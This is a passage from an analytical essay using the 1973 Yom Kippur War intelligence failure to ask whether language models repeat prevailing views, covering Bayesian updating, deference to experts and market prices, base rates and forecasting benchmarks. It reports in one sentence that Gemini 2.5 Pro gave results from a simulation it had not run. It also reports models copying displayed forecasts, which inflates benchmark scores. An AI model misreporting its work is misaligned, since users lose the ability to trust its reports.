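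One war is a small sample. If October received the highest forecast of the eleven tense fortnights, chance alone would produce that result one time in eleven. To show that models in general repeat or escape strategic conceptions, researchers would have to run the same procedure on other surprise attacks, such as Germany's on the Soviet Union in 1941 and North Korea's on South Korea in 1950, each with its own cutoff and set of false alarms.

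## Whether new evidence moves a model off the prevailing view

According to premise 3, a model will keep to the prevailing view even when a user shows it evidence against that view. Israeli Military Intelligence failed in this way in 1973, when it found a peaceful explanation for almost every sign of war.

### The signs of war in autumn 1973

Egypt and Syria had to move whole armies to the front, which they could not hide. Brookings describes what Israel learned in the last two weeks and what its intelligence officers and leaders made of it:

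| Sign | Response at the time |
|---|---|
| On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan secretly told Golda Meir that Syria's army was in position to attack and that Egypt would probably join in | Too vague, and probably guesswork |
| On 30 September the CIA passed on a report that five Syrian divisions were ready to attack | Alarmist |
| Egypt called up reserves, cancelled leave and moved ammunition to the canal | An exercise, Tahrir 41, which the Egyptian press had reported would run from 1 to 7 October |
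| Syria had 850 tanks deployed forward, up from 250 six months earlier, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries, up from 2 in May | Posturing, or fear of an Israeli attack after an air battle on 13 September |
| On 5 October Soviet aircraft began flying the families of diplomats and advisers out of both countries | Some concern at army headquarters, but no change in the estimate |

Several of these explanations were reasonable on their own. Syria had lost 13 fighters in the air battle and Israel only one, so the Syrians had some reason to expect another attack. Shalev, the head of research, also reminded Meir on 3 October that his department had been right in May.

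Listening to Egyptian soldiers would not have helped much, because most thought they were on an exercise. After the war the Israeli army surveyed 4,000 prisoners and found only one who had known on 3 October that the attack would come on the 6th. Ninety-five percent had learned of it on the morning of the attack. Of 18 captured colonels, four had known on the 4th.

The Soviet evacuation was the hardest sign to explain, because the Soviets had no reason to fly families home for an exercise. Zeira later testified that it had troubled him because he had no clear explanation for it. Israel also intercepted a call in which Iraq's ambassador in Moscow said the Soviets expected an Egyptian and Syrian attack. Military Intelligence nevertheless wrote a 43-paragraph appraisal that attributed the build-up to an exercise and still rated the probability of war as low.

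### How a conception weakens the evidence

Under Bayes' rule for updating odds, each independent sign multiplies the odds of war by its likelihood ratio. A conception can distort this calculation both by making the starting odds too low and by making each sign look nearly as probable in peace as before a war, which brings the ratio close to 1.

Suppose an analyst starts with a 5 percent chance of war, perhaps taken from a base rate. The analyst then sees ten independent signs, each twice as probable if war is coming as if it is not. The odds of 1 to 19 grow by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the probability of war rises to about 98 percent. If the analyst thinks a military exercise explains the signs, so that each is only 1.1 times as probable if war is coming, the odds grow by a factor of about 2.6 and the probability rises to 12 percent.

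A much lower prior also greatly lowers the resulting estimate. At the end of 1972, Military Intelligence formally estimated that the probability of an Egyptian attempt to cross the canal was "close to zero". If that meant 0.1 percent, even the stronger signs would raise the probability of war to only about 50 percent.

| Prior | After ten signs with ratio 2 | After ten signs with ratio 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
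| 5% | 98% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 51% | 0.3% |

More evidence of the same kind can overcome a low prior fairly quickly, but it helps much less when the likelihood ratio of each sign has been discounted. Starting from a 5 percent probability of war, it takes five signs with a ratio of 2 to make war more likely than not, but 31 signs with a ratio of 1.1. If the explanation fits the signs so well that the ratio is exactly 1, no number of them will change the probability. Confidence can also lead people to collect less evidence. In the last days before the war, Zeira chose not to switch on some highly sensitive listening systems.

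### Why the signs were not independent

The signs along the canal were not independent. Any large exercise needs reservists, ammunition and vehicles, so an analyst who has seen the reservists should expect the other two.

Suppose that a mobilisation of this size is twice as likely in the two weeks before a war as in a peaceful fortnight, and that it always produces all ten signs. Together the signs have a likelihood ratio of 2, not 1,024, and raise the probability of war from 5 percent to only about 10 percent. An analyst who gave little weight to a tenth report of trucks was therefore partly right.

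A sign with a different cause is stronger evidence. If Soviet families are ten times as likely to leave before a war as in a peaceful fortnight, adding the evacuation brings the odds of war to 20 to 19, or 51 percent. In this example, the evacuation is stronger evidence than ten signs from the canal combined.

Military Intelligence also needed a separate explanation for each front: an exercise in Egypt and nervousness in Syria. If each had a one-in-five chance of occurring in a peaceful fortnight, and the two were unrelated, they would occur together only one time in 25. An analyst who examines each front separately can miss how unlikely the combination is. Zusia Keniezer, who ran Military Intelligence's Jordan desk, connected the two fronts, concluding from Hussein's warning that Syria was coordinating its preparations with Egypt.

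All these ratios are invented. The arithmetic is easy, but in 1973 a reasonable person could have disputed every number in it. Egypt was also trying to influence the numbers by staging the exercise to make a mobilisation look normal.

### Documents that contradict a model's training

A language model could share either fault. Its training might give it a low starting probability of war, or teach it to treat signs of war as routine. Most experiments test the simpler question of whether a model answers from a document or from its training when the two disagree.

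*Task Matters* (2025) found that all the models it tested did worse when they had to give answers that contradicted what they had learned, except on tasks that required no knowledge. When a passage was only a distraction, models were less likely to follow it if it was implausible. This gives premise 3 some support, because a report of an imminent Egyptian attack would have looked implausible beside most expert writing of 1973. But giving less weight to an implausible report is not always an error, because under Bayes' rule a less likely claim needs stronger evidence.

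*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the text of a conference keynote, reports that documents persuaded models less about facts that change over time or that people dispute than about stable facts. Whether a fact was changing or disputed predicted resistance better than its popularity did. An adversary's intentions change and experts disagree about them, so a model might resist new reports on the questions where new evidence matters most. The tests used factual questions, though, and models may respond differently when making forecasts.

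Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) ran the nearest test with forecasts in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* They matched questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, with news items to make 1,613 pairs. Each model made one forecast without the news and another with it. They compared the change between the two with the change in the website's combined human forecast over the same period. The models often moved in the right direction, but by much less than the people did.

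This looks like the pattern of the analyst whose ratios are all 1.1, but there are other explanations. The models were given the title and headline of one article, while the human forecasters could read everything published in the meantime, so a smaller change may have been appropriate. The models also stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, which is too coarse to show a rise from 5 to 8 percent. They had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, very small by current standards. The larger models that Li and colleagues tested on the Middle East war of 2026 did revise their early predictions of a short conflict.

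Yuan and colleagues also treat the human forecast at each moment as the correct one. They have a good reason, since scoring against the outcome would penalize a forecaster for reasonable uncertainty. But by this standard, a model that hardly changed its forecast in the autumn of 1973 would have scored well, because the experts hardly changed theirs either.

### Whether models update as Bayes' rule requires

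Larger models seem to be better at updating on new evidence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested base models from five families and found that the larger and more capable ones changed their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' theorem.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) ran a stricter test in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein, using made-up names so that models could not rely on their training. A model received the prior probability of each class and the exact probabilities that linked classes to measurements. It then chose up to six experiments, saw the results, and stated how probable each class was. The researchers compared its answers with those of a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly.

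Without reasoning, every model tested ended up assigning the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than the program did. With reasoning, recent open models came close to the exact answer, and one, Gemma-4-31B, matched the program throughout. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly called for a simulation but reported results from one it had not run. When allowed to run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the program again.

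A recent model can therefore do the arithmetic for ten signs, but Filbry and colleagues supplied the likelihoods, which nobody could have done in 1973. A model that accepted a ratio of 1.1 for each sign and applied Bayes' rule correctly would arrive at 12 percent, like the analyst who attributes the signs to the exercise. Filbry and colleagues also used a guessing game about animals in which the model supplied the likelihoods, but this tests only whether the model's numbers are consistent with one another, and they can be consistent and still be wrong.

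The way a user asks for probabilities also affects whether they are consistent. When Filbry and colleagues asked for the probabilities of related events in separate conversations, the answers broke the rules of probability in more than half the scenarios for nearly every model and rule. When they asked in one conversation, the rate fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. An agency that asks for a prior in one conversation and a likelihood in another may be combining inconsistent probabilities.

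*BASIL* (2025) describes a procedure that could distinguish the two faults of a conception. It asks a model for the prior probability of a claim, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false, and the probability of the claim given the evidence. It then compares the last answer with the one Bayes' rule gives from the others. *BASIL* uses the procedure to measure how a model's tendency to agree with its user distorts its updating. With a dossier from October 1973, the most useful answer would be the probability of Egypt's mobilisation if Egypt were only conducting an exercise.

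Some models make the opposite mistake and discard their prior. In an example from *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a model that strongly believed a hypothesis received 25 facts that supported it and 25 that contradicted it. The model's stated probability dropped to 0.51, while a separate calculation that combined the prior with the evidence gave 0.74. Under Bayes' rule, equally strong facts on both sides cancel and leave the prior unchanged. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that irrelevant evidence also reduced models' confidence, although such evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should have no effect.

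Such a model would move off the prevailing view. If it started with a 5 percent estimate of the chance of war and read equal numbers of alarming and reassuring reports, it might raise that estimate to near 50 percent. It might do so as readily in May 1973, when no war came, as in October, when war broke out.

### Copying a forecast in the prompt

An intelligence agency would rarely give a model raw reports alone. The file would usually contain the current official estimate, and experiments with prediction markets show what models do with a number of that kind. (The price in such a market serves as a probability that an event will happen.)

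The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores models' and people's forecasts of future events. One version includes a recent market price in the prompt. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, report that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. Its forecast matched the market price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference was half a percentage point. They conclude that several models simply copy the market price.

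Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that a forecast close to the price does not prove copying, since an outside entrant's system might have looked up a newer price itself. The benchmark's own models provide better evidence because they answered the same questions with and without the price. They scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, on an index where higher is better and a constant forecast of 50 percent scores 50. Submitting the displayed price unchanged would have scored 70.9. The models evidently depended on the price for most of their accuracy, and their departures from it made the forecasts worse on average.

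Markets are usually right, so a model that copies the market's forecast will score well on most questions. A developer who chooses models by these scores will tend to favour those that stay close to a displayed consensus, and the harm will appear only when the consensus is badly wrong. Removing the forecast from the prompt may not prevent copying, because, as Paleka and colleagues note, a model with a search tool can find the crowd's forecast. They propose scoring models on how much they improve on the crowd, which would remove the reward for repeating it.

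*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models followed market data in their prompts closely but avoided extreme probabilities. Llama 4 Scout avoided them even when market prices implied that an event was almost certain. If the same is true for very unlikely events, a model told that the chance of a canal crossing was close to zero might have answered with a few percent. That would have been a better estimate in 1973, but the increase would have come from the model's tendency to avoid extremes, not from the evidence of the tanks or the evacuation.

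Instructions also affect how well a model uses an existing estimate. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied markets in which people bet on whether a given term will be mentioned. When the prompt only included the market's probability among other documents, the model forecast less accurately than the market. Telling the model to assess and revise that probability gave better results, and combining the market's forecast with the model's revision was more accurate than the market alone. An agency could likewise tell the model to revise the agency's estimate in light of the reports. But this method depends on a good starting estimate. If the estimate starts at 0.1 percent, even a correct revision may not go far enough, as the table above shows.

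### Deference to experts

An official estimate also carries the authority of the people who wrote it. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, tested how much authority matters with 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three datasets. They told four models, including DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, that up to nine others had all given the same answer. The others were friends, experts or language models, and their answer was wrong about half the time. This is how often the models followed nine sources that were all wrong:

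| Type of question | Nine experts | Nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

The models would have made some of these errors anyway, since they got 10 to 12 percent of the reading questions wrong on their own. But each reading question came with a relevant passage, and the experts gave no reasons.

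Bajaj and Tiganj could also measure the effect on the odds for Llama 3.3. On reading questions, nine wrong experts shifted the log odds towards the wrong answer by 7.97 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 2,900. Ten signs of war, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would multiply the odds of war by only 1,024.

That may be reasonable, even though it sounds absurd. If nine experts are each right 90 percent of the time and judge independently, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 9⁹, or nearly 390 million. If all nine took their answer from a single report that is right 90 percent of the time, the ratio is 9. The prompt contained no information about which case applied, and summaries in which several agencies agree seldom contain it either. In 1973, the agencies' agreement was closer to the single-report case.

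Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, tested whether disagreement makes a model abandon an answer it has already reached. Models answered 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle it. Tang and Lin then told the models, without giving a reason, that another assistant disagreed, and in some cases that this assistant specialised in the field. When the other assistant was described as a specialist, accuracy fell in all five models in the main test, by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points.

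The explanation is mostly arithmetic. If a is the share of first answers that are right, h the share of right answers the model abandons, and b the share of wrong answers it corrects, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × b − a × h

A model that starts out 90 percent accurate has nine right answers for every wrong one, so its accuracy improves only if it corrects wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it abandons right ones. The models changed wrong answers more readily than right ones, but not by enough. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 16.9 percent of its right answers when the dissenter was a specialist and 10.0 percent when the dissenter was anonymous.

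Gemini 2.0 Flash was slightly more accurate when the dissenter was labeled a specialist than when the dissenter was anonymous. When both kinds of dissenter gave the same two-sentence argument, the specialist label raised reversals by about 5 points in three older models and by 2 points across four newer ones. On a smaller set of 250 questions, the newer models GPT-5.6-terra, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all lost accuracy after a specialist disagreed. Only Claude Opus 4.8 was selective enough about changing its answers to avoid a loss.

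A model that had read the September reports and correctly judged war likely might therefore drop that judgement on learning that Military Intelligence disagreed. Deference may be stronger in such a case than in this experiment, because the excerpts usually determined the answer, whereas no document in 1973 settled what Sadat would do. Bajaj and Tiganj found the most deference on moral questions, where the right answer is least clear, although the models also made more errors on those questions without any expert opinion.

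Tang and Lin tested a prompt that told a model to change its answer only if the evidence warranted it. Harmful reversals fell from 171 to 76 when the dissenter gave only an answer, but the prompt helped less in a separate test where the dissenter also gave an argument. It may therefore help less against a document like Military Intelligence's appraisal of 5 October, which contained 43 paragraphs of argument.

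### Taking the conception from the briefing papers

A model could thus repeat a conception that was not in its training text. For example, a model trained on open text would first encounter the secret Egyptian version of the concept in the briefing papers. The model could then state the concept even if Premise 3 were false, because it would be following evidence that included the organization's own interpretation.

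The layout of a briefing probably adds to the effect, because assessments tend to come first and raw reports later, often in annexes. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models documents that contradicted one another and found that they consistently favoured the earlier evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measured this bias by moving one piece of supporting evidence within an otherwise identical prompt. In one group of models, the largest bias towards evidence in first place was about one deciban, a step on a logarithmic scale that multiplies the odds by about 1.26. Reasoning before answering reduced the bias by about half a deciban in the pairs of models compared.

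A factor of 1.26 raises a 5 percent chance of war to only about 6 percent, so document order alone would hardly create a strategic misconception. But an official assessment at the top of a file also comes with expert authority, agreement among agencies and a long argument. None of these experiments measured the combined effect of all these influences.

The assessment also supplies harmless explanations for the warning signs. Once a model has read that the Egyptian army is holding an exercise, Tahrir 41, each later report of trucks, reservists or ammunition seems about as likely if Egypt is exercising as if it is preparing to attack, so the report barely changes the model's estimate of war. Good reasoning would not correct this, because it would start from the assumption that the exercise explains the reports.

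This evidence suggests that a current model is more likely to repeat the analysts' second fault, discounting the signs, than to hold on to a low prior from its training. Older and smaller models moved too little, but the more consistent finding is that models change their answers to match what the prompt contains, especially when it comes from experts. Nobody has yet tested this on an ambiguous military build-up in which the model must estimate the likelihood ratios itself.

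An agency could keep its own assessments out of the prompt and supply only raw reports. In 1973 that would have removed the estimate of "low probability" but not the explanation behind it, because Egyptian newspapers had reported the Tahrir 41 exercise.

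## Getting a model to state base rates

An agency that removes its own estimate from the prompt still has to give the model a starting probability of war. A base rate can provide one without relying on the agency's theory, because it comes from counting how often comparable situations ended in an attack.

A base rate can correct one of a conception's two faults, a starting estimate that is too low. It does not help an analyst who explains every sign of war as part of an exercise, because a count of past wars is no guide to how seriously to take a Soviet evacuation.

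### Which cases to count

Eli Zeira, the head of Military Intelligence in 1973, later used a story about two parrots to explain why it is difficult to warn of war. Every day, a red parrot predicts war and a blue parrot predicts no war. The blue parrot is right for thousands of days in a row, and Zeira asked which of them a listener would believe. Azar Gat, who studies war at Tel Aviv University, retells the story in INSS's *Strategic Surprise—Always?* (2024).

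In Zeira's parrot example, the *reference class*, meaning the set of past cases counted, is days. An analyst in October 1973 could have counted alerts instead. There had been three since the start of 1971: one around the end of that year (Sadat's "year of decision"), one late in 1972, and one in the spring of 1973, when Marwan warned that war would come in May. All three passed without an attack.

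A simple proportion would put the chance of war at the next alert at zero, which is absurd after three cases. Pierre-Simon Laplace's *rule of succession* avoids this:

probability of war at the next alert = (wars so far + 1) / (alerts so far + 2)

The rule assumes that, before any alerts, every possible rate of war per alert from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. If the true rate is p, the chance of three quiet alerts is (1 − p)³, so high rates become less plausible after each one. The average of the rates that remain, weighted by their plausibility, is

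∫ p(1 − p)³ dp / ∫ (1 − p)³ dp = (1/20) / (1/4) = 20 percent

The same rule gives very different answers for the same 33 months:

| What the analyst counts | Cases without an Egyptian attack | Chance of an attack in the next case |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 1,009 | 0.1% |
| Fortnights | 72 | 1.4% |
| Alerts | 3 | 20% |

The daily and fortnightly figures agree, since fourteen days at 0.1 percent make about 1.4 percent. But they describe an ordinary day or fortnight, and most of the blue parrot's record comes from days when nobody was massing tanks, unlike the first week of October 1973.

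The 20 percent figure depends on the rule's starting assumption. Before any alerts, the rule gives a 50 percent chance of war at the first one, which few analysts would accept. If an analyst instead starts from 5 percent, and trusts that figure as much as if it came from one war in twenty earlier alerts, three more quiet alerts lower it to 1 in 23, or 4.3 percent. Either way, three quiet alerts are far too few to justify an estimate "close to zero". Under Laplace's rule, an analyst would need 998 quiet alerts to reach 0.1 percent.

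The alerts may not have been comparable either. By October, Sadat had seen another summit and another round of diplomacy pass without getting Sinai back. An adversary may also postpone an attack when it sees the other side preparing, in which case an alert with no attack after it is poor evidence that the danger was imaginary.

An analyst could also count large deployments by states that had openly declared an aim of recovering territory. This class fits Egypt's motive better and might give a higher rate, but it is much harder to count. It includes Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982, but also every such deployment that ended with the troops going home, and those are easy to overlook. A model that lists cases from memory will probably include too many wars, because people write far more about wars than about crises that ended without one. It would do better with a catalogue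 of military crises compiled for some other purpose.

A conception can also influence the choice of reference class. A model that had absorbed the Israeli concept might count "attacks by states that lack the aircraft to reach enemy airfields", and one that had absorbed the American version might count "attacks by states that expect to lose". Both classes would give a low rate and look like neutral history, so a user who asks for one base rate may get a percentage based on the conception.

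### Gat's claim that surprise always succeeds

Gat lists 13 twentieth-century wars that began with an attempt at strategic surprise, from Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. He says that the attempt succeeded every time and insists that the list is complete.

This estimates the chance of surprise if an attack comes, not the chance that an attack will come, because the list leaves out every build-up that ended peacefully. Gat notes that reading a build-up as political pressure is correct in many cases that do not lead to war. A model asked about Egypt's intentions would therefore not answer the question by saying that "surprise succeeded in 13 cases out of 13".

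Gat considers two objections to his count. The first is that failed attempts may have gone unrecorded, and he reasonably replies that historians know too much about the century's wars for that to be likely. The second is that an attacker who sees the victim preparing can wait, so attacks go ahead only when surprise is likely to succeed. Gat answers that an unbroken run of successes is still astonishing. But if attackers wait for a good moment, we should expect a long run of successes, and the defenders who stayed alert would not appear on the list. Drawing up the list also takes some judgement. For example, Gat leaves out Germany's invasion of Poland in 1939, which came without a declaration of war but after Poland had begun to mobilise.

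His yes-or-no measure of surprise also hides differences that mattered on the battlefield. The 1973 war counts as a success for Egypt and Syria, but Gat writes that Israel sent its 7th Armoured Brigade to the Golan Heights in early October, raising the number of tanks there from 77 to 177, even though Military Intelligence expected no war. He credits this move, and the forward basing of a reserve brigade during the spring alert, with saving the Golan.

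The claim is most useful for judging an official reassurance. Suppose agencies call an attack unlikely in 95 percent of quiet fortnights and also before 80 percent of attacks. This is more generous to them than Gat's record suggests. The reassurance has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.95, or 0.84, so it lowers a 5 percent chance of war to only 4.2 percent. A model that cut its estimate to near zero because Military Intelligence was confident would give that confidence far too much weight.

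The one prominent exception since then came in February 2022, when American intelligence announced that Russia was about to invade Ukraine and gave a date that was off by two days. Gat suspects that the warning came from a source inside the Russian leadership rather than from reasoning about the troop build-up. The Ukrainian authorities could see the same build-up and interpreted it as coercion.

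### How small a probability justifies mobilising

Whether 1.4 percent or 20 percent is a worrying number depends on what a government can do about it. Suppose that mobilising the reserves for a fortnight costs 1 unit, that meeting an attack without them costs 50, and that mobilising averts the whole of that loss. If p is the probability of an attack in that fortnight, doing nothing has an expected cost of 50p, and mobilising costs 1. Mobilising is therefore the cheaper choice when

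p > 1/50, or 2 percent

A model's answer that "an attack is unlikely" is not enough to decide whether to mobilise, because "unlikely" covers both 0.5 percent and 10 percent, and the threshold for mobilising lies between them. In October 1973, the decision would have depended on the choice of reference class. The rate for an ordinary fortnight, 1.4 percent, is too low to justify mobilising, but both estimates from the alerts, 4.3 and 20 percent, are high enough.

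The threshold also means that most justified mobilisations will turn out unnecessary. At exactly 2 percent, a government would mobilise fifty times, at a total cost of 50, to avert one loss of 50. At 20 percent, it would mobilise five times for each war. The calculation leaves out the trust lost through false alarms.

These figures are invented, and Israel's leaders would have argued about all of them. If mobilising averts only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 4 percent. Mobilising can also provoke the enemy. Gat writes that even after the warning on the day of the war, Israeli armour stayed back too long because commanders feared that Egypt would mistake its movement for preparation to attack. A government that counts this risk against mobilising will need a higher probability before it acts.

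A country like Israel also can't stay mobilised indefinitely, because its reservists have civilian jobs. On these figures, mobilising for all 26 fortnights of a year would cost 26 units and, at the ordinary rate of 1.4 percent a fortnight, avert an expected loss of about 18. Smaller measures can make sense at much lower probabilities. If moving one brigade costs 0.05 units and averts a loss of 10, it is worth doing when the probability is above 0.5 percent.

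The government is responsible for setting the costs, and the model only needs to give the probability of a stated event in a stated period so that somebody can compare it with the threshold.

### How well models forecast on average

Current AI systems are good enough at ordinary forecasting that an agency would want their forecasts. ForecastBench compares them with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from this group. The best came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. Bastani and colleagues had earlier projected parity for late 2026.

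ForecastBench has two kinds of question. *Dataset questions* come from regular data series such as share prices and conflict statistics, and *market questions* come from forecasting websites. The institute points out that dataset questions suit language models because they reward looking up a lot of data and establishing base rates. Market questions more often concern one-off events. Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on them.

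The superforecasters in the comparison made their forecasts in 2024, on other questions, and the institute relies on a statistical adjustment that it says becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round of human forecasts for this autumn. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters worked under severe time pressure and without the teams that usually improve their accuracy. In *Not So Fast*, the company also complains that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are hardly judgements about novel events.

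It is also unclear how much the systems add to the consensus. According to Dominus, by 11 August no forecaster on ForecastBench had beaten the market price on market questions, after a correction for testing 527 forecasters at once. The superforecasters' median had not beaten it either, so the market price is a demanding standard. But an agency worried about a shared mistake needs a forecaster that can disagree with the consensus and be right.

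Metaculus ran a more recent comparison between January and April 2026. Its ten professional forecasters and a team of the best AI systems answered the same 99 questions, and the systems did not see the professionals' forecasts. A score of zero means the two groups were equally accurate, and a negative score means the humans were more accurate. Metaculus reports that the AI team scored −1.25, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, compared with −20.03 a year earlier. Nine of the ten professionals still individually scored higher than every AI system.

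On 5 September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies cautions in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* that such tournaments are closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. He thinks the systems' main advantage is speed, which lets them base nearly every part of a forecast on explicit historical rates where a person would have to rely on judgement.

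### Why average scores hide the rare breaks

A forecaster can do well on all these measures and still be useless in October 1973. *Calibration* means that events given a probability of 10 percent, for example, happen about 10 percent of the time. Paleka and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this measure with a papal election among 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1 percent chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10 percent to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5 percent to each of the rest. The second forecaster is less well calibrated but much more useful. Similarly, a model that gave a 1.4 percent chance of war in every fortnight from 1971 to October 1973 would have been almost perfectly calibrated but would have given no warning of the war.

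The Brier score has a related problem. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions that are coin tosses and 50 about rare events that happen 5 percent of the time. A forecaster who only states these base rates scores about 0.149, where lower is better. Predicting every rare event perfectly, with no skill on the coin tosses, improves the score to 0.125. Predicting the coin tosses modestly better, with no skill on the rare events, improves it to about 0.1. A developer who chooses models by average score will therefore pick the one with no skill at predicting rare events, such as wars.

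Even measuring the calibration of forecasts about wars is difficult, because a question such as "Will Egypt attack before the end of 1975?" can close early only if the answer is yes. A researcher who collects all the closed questions in late 1973 will include the attack but leave out questions that are still open because nothing has happened, so the forecasters will seem to have underestimated the danger. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) found 35 such events in data from Metaculus. Including them raised the observed frequency of events at a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. An error of that size matters little for an election, but it is large when the threshold for concern is 2 percent.

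*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) is the closest test of how models handle abrupt changes in a country's level of violence. In each of 660 test cases across 22 countries, a model had to predict whether a country's deaths in armed conflict would rise above 130 percent of their recent level during a given 30-day period. For the four countries with the most English-language news coverage per violent event (Israel, Iran, Belarus and Poland), GPT-4o answered no in all 120 cases, so it missed all five escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023.

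Llama 3.3 made the opposite mistake in many places. It answered yes in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least coverage, although only 53 of them escalated. Judging by its precision and recall, it also answered yes for Israel in all 30 test months, so it would have been right about October 2023 and wrong about the other 29 months. Nemkova concludes that the models were classifying countries as violent or peaceful rather than forecasting.

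For comparison, Nemkova trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, on eleven measures of recent violence without telling it which country they came from. The table applies the invented costs of 1 for an alarm and 50 for a missed event to the 120 cases from the four well-covered countries:

| Forecaster | Alarms | Escalations caught | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 of 5 | 250 |
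| Llama 3.3 | 35 | 2 of 5 | 185 |
| GPT-4o with recent event counts | 27 | 3 of 5 | 127 |
| An alarm in every case | 120 | 5 of 5 | 120 |
| Logistic regression | 22 | 5 of 5 | 22 |

At these costs, raising an alarm every month would have cost less than relying on any of the language models' answers. The recent counts improved GPT-4o's results here, though it still missed October 2023. Over all 660 cases, the recent counts made both models' results worse.

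The yes-or-no format partly explains GPT-4o's result. Five escalations in 120 cases is a rate of 4.2 percent. A forecaster who knew this rate but could not tell which cases were more likely to escalate would also answer no every time if yes meant "more likely than not". A forecaster who thought escalation impossible would give the same answers. But if the alarm should be raised whenever the risk is above 2 percent, the first forecaster should raise it in every case and the second in none.

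Both models are old, and the regression had more detailed data than they did. A rise in monthly deaths is also a much smaller event than a war between states. The results are a reason to test newer systems in this way, but they don't show that those systems would fail. High scores on ForecastBench can't replace such a test, because a system can earn them mostly on questions that depend little on predicting a rare break from the usual pattern.

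### Prompts that favour the status quo

Some of the caution in models' forecasts comes from their instructions. Metaculus gives all its own bots the same prompt, which tells them to write down the time left until the question resolves, the outcome "if nothing changed", and a scenario for each answer. The prompt adds that skilled forecasters lean towards the status quo because change is usually slow. This is good advice for most questions, but in October 1973 it would have pushed a model towards the official estimate.

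Metaculus used this prompt to compare 65 bots, not to test its wording, so the results don't show how much the reminder lowers forecasts of change or whether asking for a base rate first would improve them. A model can identify the status quo in early October 1973 as peace without counting anything. To state a base rate, it has to choose a class of cases and count them, and if the class is alerts, the base rate of war can be well above zero.

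Base rates can also mislead when the process behind them has changed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, forecasters usually win contests by taking a historical rate and adjusting it slightly for the present case. It suggests that this method may do badly on AI progress, which leading forecasters have underestimated year after year. Others consulted for the piece see these underestimates as one large correlated miss rather than a flaw in the method. Sadat's move to a limited war was a change of this kind. Egypt stayed quiet in 1971 and 1972 while he was still waiting for aircraft, so those years were a poor guide to what he would do once he stopped waiting.

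Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found that adding news to the prompt improved models' forecasts in some subject areas and worsened them in others. They attribute the worse forecasts partly to models giving too much weight to rumours and the latest reports.

The wording of the question also affects how a model interprets a military build-up. Li and colleagues gave models only news from before the American and Israeli strikes on Iran of 28 February 2026, and asked whether the United States was likely to strike. Gemini 3.1 Flash answered that observers in the region widely saw the American build-up as genuine preparation for a campaign. When the next question asked whether Washington might prefer sanctions or diplomacy, Gemini called a "coercive diplomatic" outcome the most likely path, and GPT-5.4 also treated the build-up largely as leverage. Claude Sonnet 4.6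 still answered that the deployment had gone too far for diplomacy to come first. An agency that asked Gemini only one of these questions would have received a warning or a reassurance, depending on which it asked.

A better request would fix the event and the period, and ask for several reference classes before giving the model any official estimate. At least one class should be based on what the adversary wants and another on what its army is doing. For each class, the model should list the cases that ended without an attack as well as those that ended in one, so that an analyst can check them and add missing ones. It should then give a probability from each class, say which class fits best and why, and compare the range of probabilities with the government's threshold.

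For early October 1973, such an answer might have given a base rate of 1.4 percent for an ordinary fortnight and between 4 and 20 percent for an alert, and favoured the alert figure because two armies were massing at once. That would have justified mobilising at the costs assumed here. But it would not have explained why Sadat might start a war he expected to lose, and officials who thought that impossible could have replied that none of the cases applied to him.

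## Getting a model to state minority hypotheses

A base rate does not explain why a particular adversary would attack. In October 1973 the missing explanation was Sadat's plan for a limited crossing of the canal under missile cover, meant to force negotiations. Few analysts held this hypothesis, although Merrick's State Department memorandum came close to it. An agency that wants a language model to supply such a hypothesis has to set it three tasks:

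- *naming* the alternative, so that it appears on the list of possible explanations
- *arguing* for it, by building the best case that the evidence allows
- *weighing* it, by giving it a probability that somebody could defend

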